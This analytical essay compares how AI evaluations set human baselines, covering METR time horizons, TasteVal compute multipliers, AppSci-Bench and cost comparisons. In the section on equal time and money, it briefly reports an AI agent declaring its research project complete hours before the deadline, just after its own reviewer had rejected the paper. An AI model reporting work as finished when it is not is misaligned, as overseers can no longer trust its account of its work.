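Even when baseliners try as hard as they can, their results depend on who they are and what they have to work with. An engineer who maintains a piece of software can often fix it in minutes, while an equally skilled engineer new to the code may spend an hour finding the right file. Someone with an AI assistant may beat someone without one. Evaluators disagree about which of these people to compare with AI systems, and about whether to give the people and the systems the same time, computing power or money.

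### Insiders, outsiders and the general public

METR used its own code to test the effect of context. Kwa and colleagues took five recent problems from an internal METR repository, where a project's code is stored, and split one that contained two jobs, making six problems in total. They recorded how long the maintainers, the staff who look after the code, took to solve each one. Outside contractors attempted four of the six, and three AI models attempted all of them. The maintainers graded the contractors' and models' solutions by hand, as they would review a colleague's work. A solution they could accept unchanged scored 1, and one that needed minor but essential changes scored 0.25.

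The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One task required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The contractors were often unfamiliar with the project's tools. The models could use the tools but had difficulty with the wider codebase, and none completed the comments task in about 30 attempts.

The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. For example, OpenAI's o1 had a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes. If its success rate fell with task length as steeply as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, its predicted average score on the four shared problems would be about 83% using the maintainers' times and about 31% using the contractors'. Its actual average was 43%. This is weak evidence, because o1 scored at least 85% on two of the problems and zero on the other two.

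In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin treats the gap between contractors and maintainers as near-proof that METR's human times are inflated. If a task takes METR's baseliners five hours but takes an engineer with more relevant expertise only one, a five-hour horizon exaggerates how well a model could replace that engineer. Witkin also objects that METR found its 140 HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks, so they cannot represent humans in general.

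Witkin is right that METR's time horizons should not be read as the time an insider would need, and METR itself compares its baseliners to new hires. But the repository test does not show that HCAST times are inflated by a similar factor. METR designed the HCAST tasks, unlike the repository problems, to need little context. Kwa and colleagues also think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make tasks look shorter.

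Witkin also suggests that better-matched experts would save time mostly on the long tasks, which would make AI progress look slower. METR's data on familiarity suggest the opposite. The maintainers were at least 14 times as fast as contractors on the five-minute problems but only about five and a half times as fast on a 20-minute one, although the contractor's solution to that one still needed work. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes, but on two fixes estimated at one to four hours, they stayed within the estimates, taking two to three hours.

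If familiarity saves the most time on short tasks, then measuring tasks by insiders' time makes long tasks look longer relative to short ones, so progress looks faster. Time horizons doubled about every 70 days using the SWE-bench estimates, compared with every 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. But familiarity with a codebase is different from expertise in a field, so Witkin's prediction remains untested.

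In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a very different reference group: a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want to measure how close AI systems are to general intelligence, which they divide into ten faculties such as memory, attention and social cognition. The adults and the AI systems would get the same tests, instructions and tools, and the researchers would report the percentage of people that each system outperforms in each faculty. They require secondary education because they want to predict performance in real situations, which often call on knowledge from schooling.

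This sample would be of little use to METR, because most adults cannot program a graphics processor and a model that managed one such task in ten would outrank nearly all of them. But machine learning engineers would be an equally poor reference group for general intelligence, because their skill at optimizing code has little to do with how well most people remember a conversation or judge a social situation. Evaluators can use a population percentile to help judge whether AI can match most people, and an expert baseline to help judge whether it could do a specialist's work.

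### Whether people may use AI

METR banned AI tools for HCAST, so its completion times measure how long a task takes a person without AI. The ban keeps this measure stable, because if baseliners could use the latest models, the same task would take less time every year, and a model's time horizon could shrink even if its abilities had not changed. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons on a different benchmark, gives this as one reason its results are not directly comparable with METR's. Its human times are estimates for a typical AI researcher working without AI.

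METR let the human experts in RE-Bench use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the human scores. Because the pass mark was the average expert's score, models had to match people who may have used AI. This comparison is useful to an employer whose researchers already work with AI and who wants to know whether AI alone would do as well. But the result goes out of date quickly, because the experts had only the AI assistants available in 2024.

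A comparison between people using AI and AI working alone is easier to interpret when both sides use the same model. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems build AI agents for seven business tasks, such as checking supplier invoices or serving bank customers. The builder interviews a simulated business user, explores the company's data and submits an agent, which the researchers test on new cases. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, with Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with Opus 4.8 working alone, so the difference is a rough estimate of what a person adds to the model.

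Across the seven tasks, the people averaged 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly above the 0.54 that Opus 4.8 averaged alone. They were much better at finding out what the business user wanted, uncovering 83% of the requirements compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. The conditions were not fully matched. Opus 4.8 worked in the researchers' own agent software, where models generally did worse than in Claude Code, but its average includes only successful builds.

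*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) takes a third approach to separate research judgement from programming skill. The human experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but they and the models under test all handed their programming to the same AI coder, Opus 4.8. Researchers who program slowly are therefore not penalised, and the scores mainly reflect who chooses better experiments.

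### Equal computing power in TasteVal

TasteVal consists of eight machine learning research tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. They published one unused task as an example. In it, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens (fragments of words) from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The goal is for a small language model trained on those tokens to predict new text as well as possible.

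The researcher, human or model, describes an experiment in words. The coder runs it on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, and reports the results, which the researcher uses to plan the next experiment. The coder is not told whether the researcher is a person or a model. Other AI models check its reports to stop it adding research ideas of its own. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Only hours when the processor is busy count towards the 40, so a researcher can think for longer without using up processor time.

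Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each expert was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field and writing a short literature review, which gave them some of the context that METR's contractors lacked. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

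The main result is a compute multiplier. If the expert baseline needs 40 GPU hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. The weaker attempt counts as having used its whole budget, and the stronger one only the hours it took to reach that score. If a model with a budget of 40 GPU hours finishes at a score the expert reached after ten, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. This direct comparison doesn't count any improvement beyond the expert's final score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 and then convert the results.

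Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15–4.37), so it needed less than half as much processor time as the expert baseline. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also had multipliers above 1, at 1.7 and 1.6, but their confidence intervals include 1.

The lead is much smaller if both sides use their whole budget and only the final scores count. By that measure, Opus 5.5 improved on a deliberately weak starting solution 1.14 times as much as the expert did. Late in a project, many more hours may raise the score only slightly, so a small lead in score can correspond to a large lead in hours. The choice of measure also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. The compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, while the measure based on final scores has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023.

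### The best expert or the average one

TasteVal compares the best of about three human attempts at each task with the average of six model runs, which favours the humans. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A model as good as the experts, and just as variable, would therefore appear worse than them. Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert is probably larger than its multiplier of 2.3 suggests.

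The results of Srivastava and colleagues show how much this choice can matter:

| Task | Average of two people | Better person | Average of three AI builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Recording customer calls | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
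| Questions about customer data | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The AI beat the average person on three of the seven tasks, but it beat the better person only at making slides.

A best-attempt baseline also depends on how many people the evaluators recruit. With ten experts per task, TasteVal's best attempts would probably have been better and Opus 5.5's multiplier lower, without any change in the model. The confidence interval does not account for this, because Jaffe and Sherburn varied the tasks and model runs but kept the expert baseline fixed. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than 1.15–4.37, and the lower end of that range is already close to 1. Burnell and colleagues suggest the 99th percentile of their sample as a demanding standard, partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify, but three experts are too few to estimate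 a 99th percentile.

A company deciding whether to hire someone should care about the average expert, since it cannot know in advance who will do best. The best expert matters more for judging whether AI can advance a field, where one good solution may be enough. By the same reasoning, evaluators should also count the best of several model runs.

### Equal time and equal money

Even when people and AI agents are given equal time, the agents often stop early. In AppSci-Bench, people had about four hours, while Opus 4.8 typically finished in 13 minutes. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agents left more than half of their budget for AI model use unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. TasteVal prevents this by making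 models continue until the budget runs out. Without such a rule, the comparison partly measures persistence, as METR's did when its human baseliners gave up.

Results can also depend on how a fixed amount of processor time is divided. In *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark on speeding up the software that AI systems run on, one long run beat the best of several short ones in nine of 12 comparisons with the same total GPU hours. TasteVal does not limit how much a model thinks. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its costs rose by 53% and its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the confidence interval for efficiency includes the possibility of no improvement.

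AI has a far larger advantage in TasteVal when both sides have the same amount of money to spend. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including processor time, and an expert run cost $9,123, enough for about 32 Opus 5.5 runs. Most of the expert cost was pay, since the experts worked a median of 67 hours at an average of $119 an hour.

People can still be more cost-effective than AI agents on larger budgets, if the agents run out of useful ideas sooner. METR (2026) proposes measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to The Decoder, some models had expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with about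 $250,000 of human effort on the contest so far.

The newest models METR tested were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending for four TasteVal tasks, and on these Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people for less money, so people did not become better value at any budget. The two studies used different models and different tasks, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast in their results.

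### Tidy tasks and real jobs

Even a perfectly matched comparison may be a poor guide to real jobs if the tasks are too tidy. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a program scores all of their tasks, that none involves working with other people or agents, and that few penalize a single mistake. Witkin argues that this makes METR's main chart misleading. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its headline result. Models may also have seen some of the answers in training. Witkin could check 35 of the 46 HCAST task families METR used and found public solutions for 11.

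The 2025 paper's messiness analysis partly addresses the objection about tidy tasks. Success rates were lower on messier tasks, but progress was similar. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the tidier and the messier half. The 30% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because messier tasks tend to be longer, which explains part of the low success rate, and because the figure predates every model of the past year and a half.

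Mess also doesn't always hurt AI more than people. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave meaningless names to the files and folders in a task that involves finding a fact in a collection of documents. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had referred to the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it and guessed. When the instructions left out the phrase, o1 searched more widely.

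METR found that AI progress is equally fast on messier tasks, but its analysis covers only tasks with up to eight of the 16 messy features. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15, so the finding may not extend to tasks like that.

Jaffe and Sherburn rate their own tasks at 7.5 on the same scale. They tested one kind of mess directly by hiding the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to devise their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The two multipliers fell by similar proportions, which fits METR's finding that mess lowers success without slowing models' improvement over time. The experts could always see their scores, so the experiment does not show how much worse they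 would have done without them.
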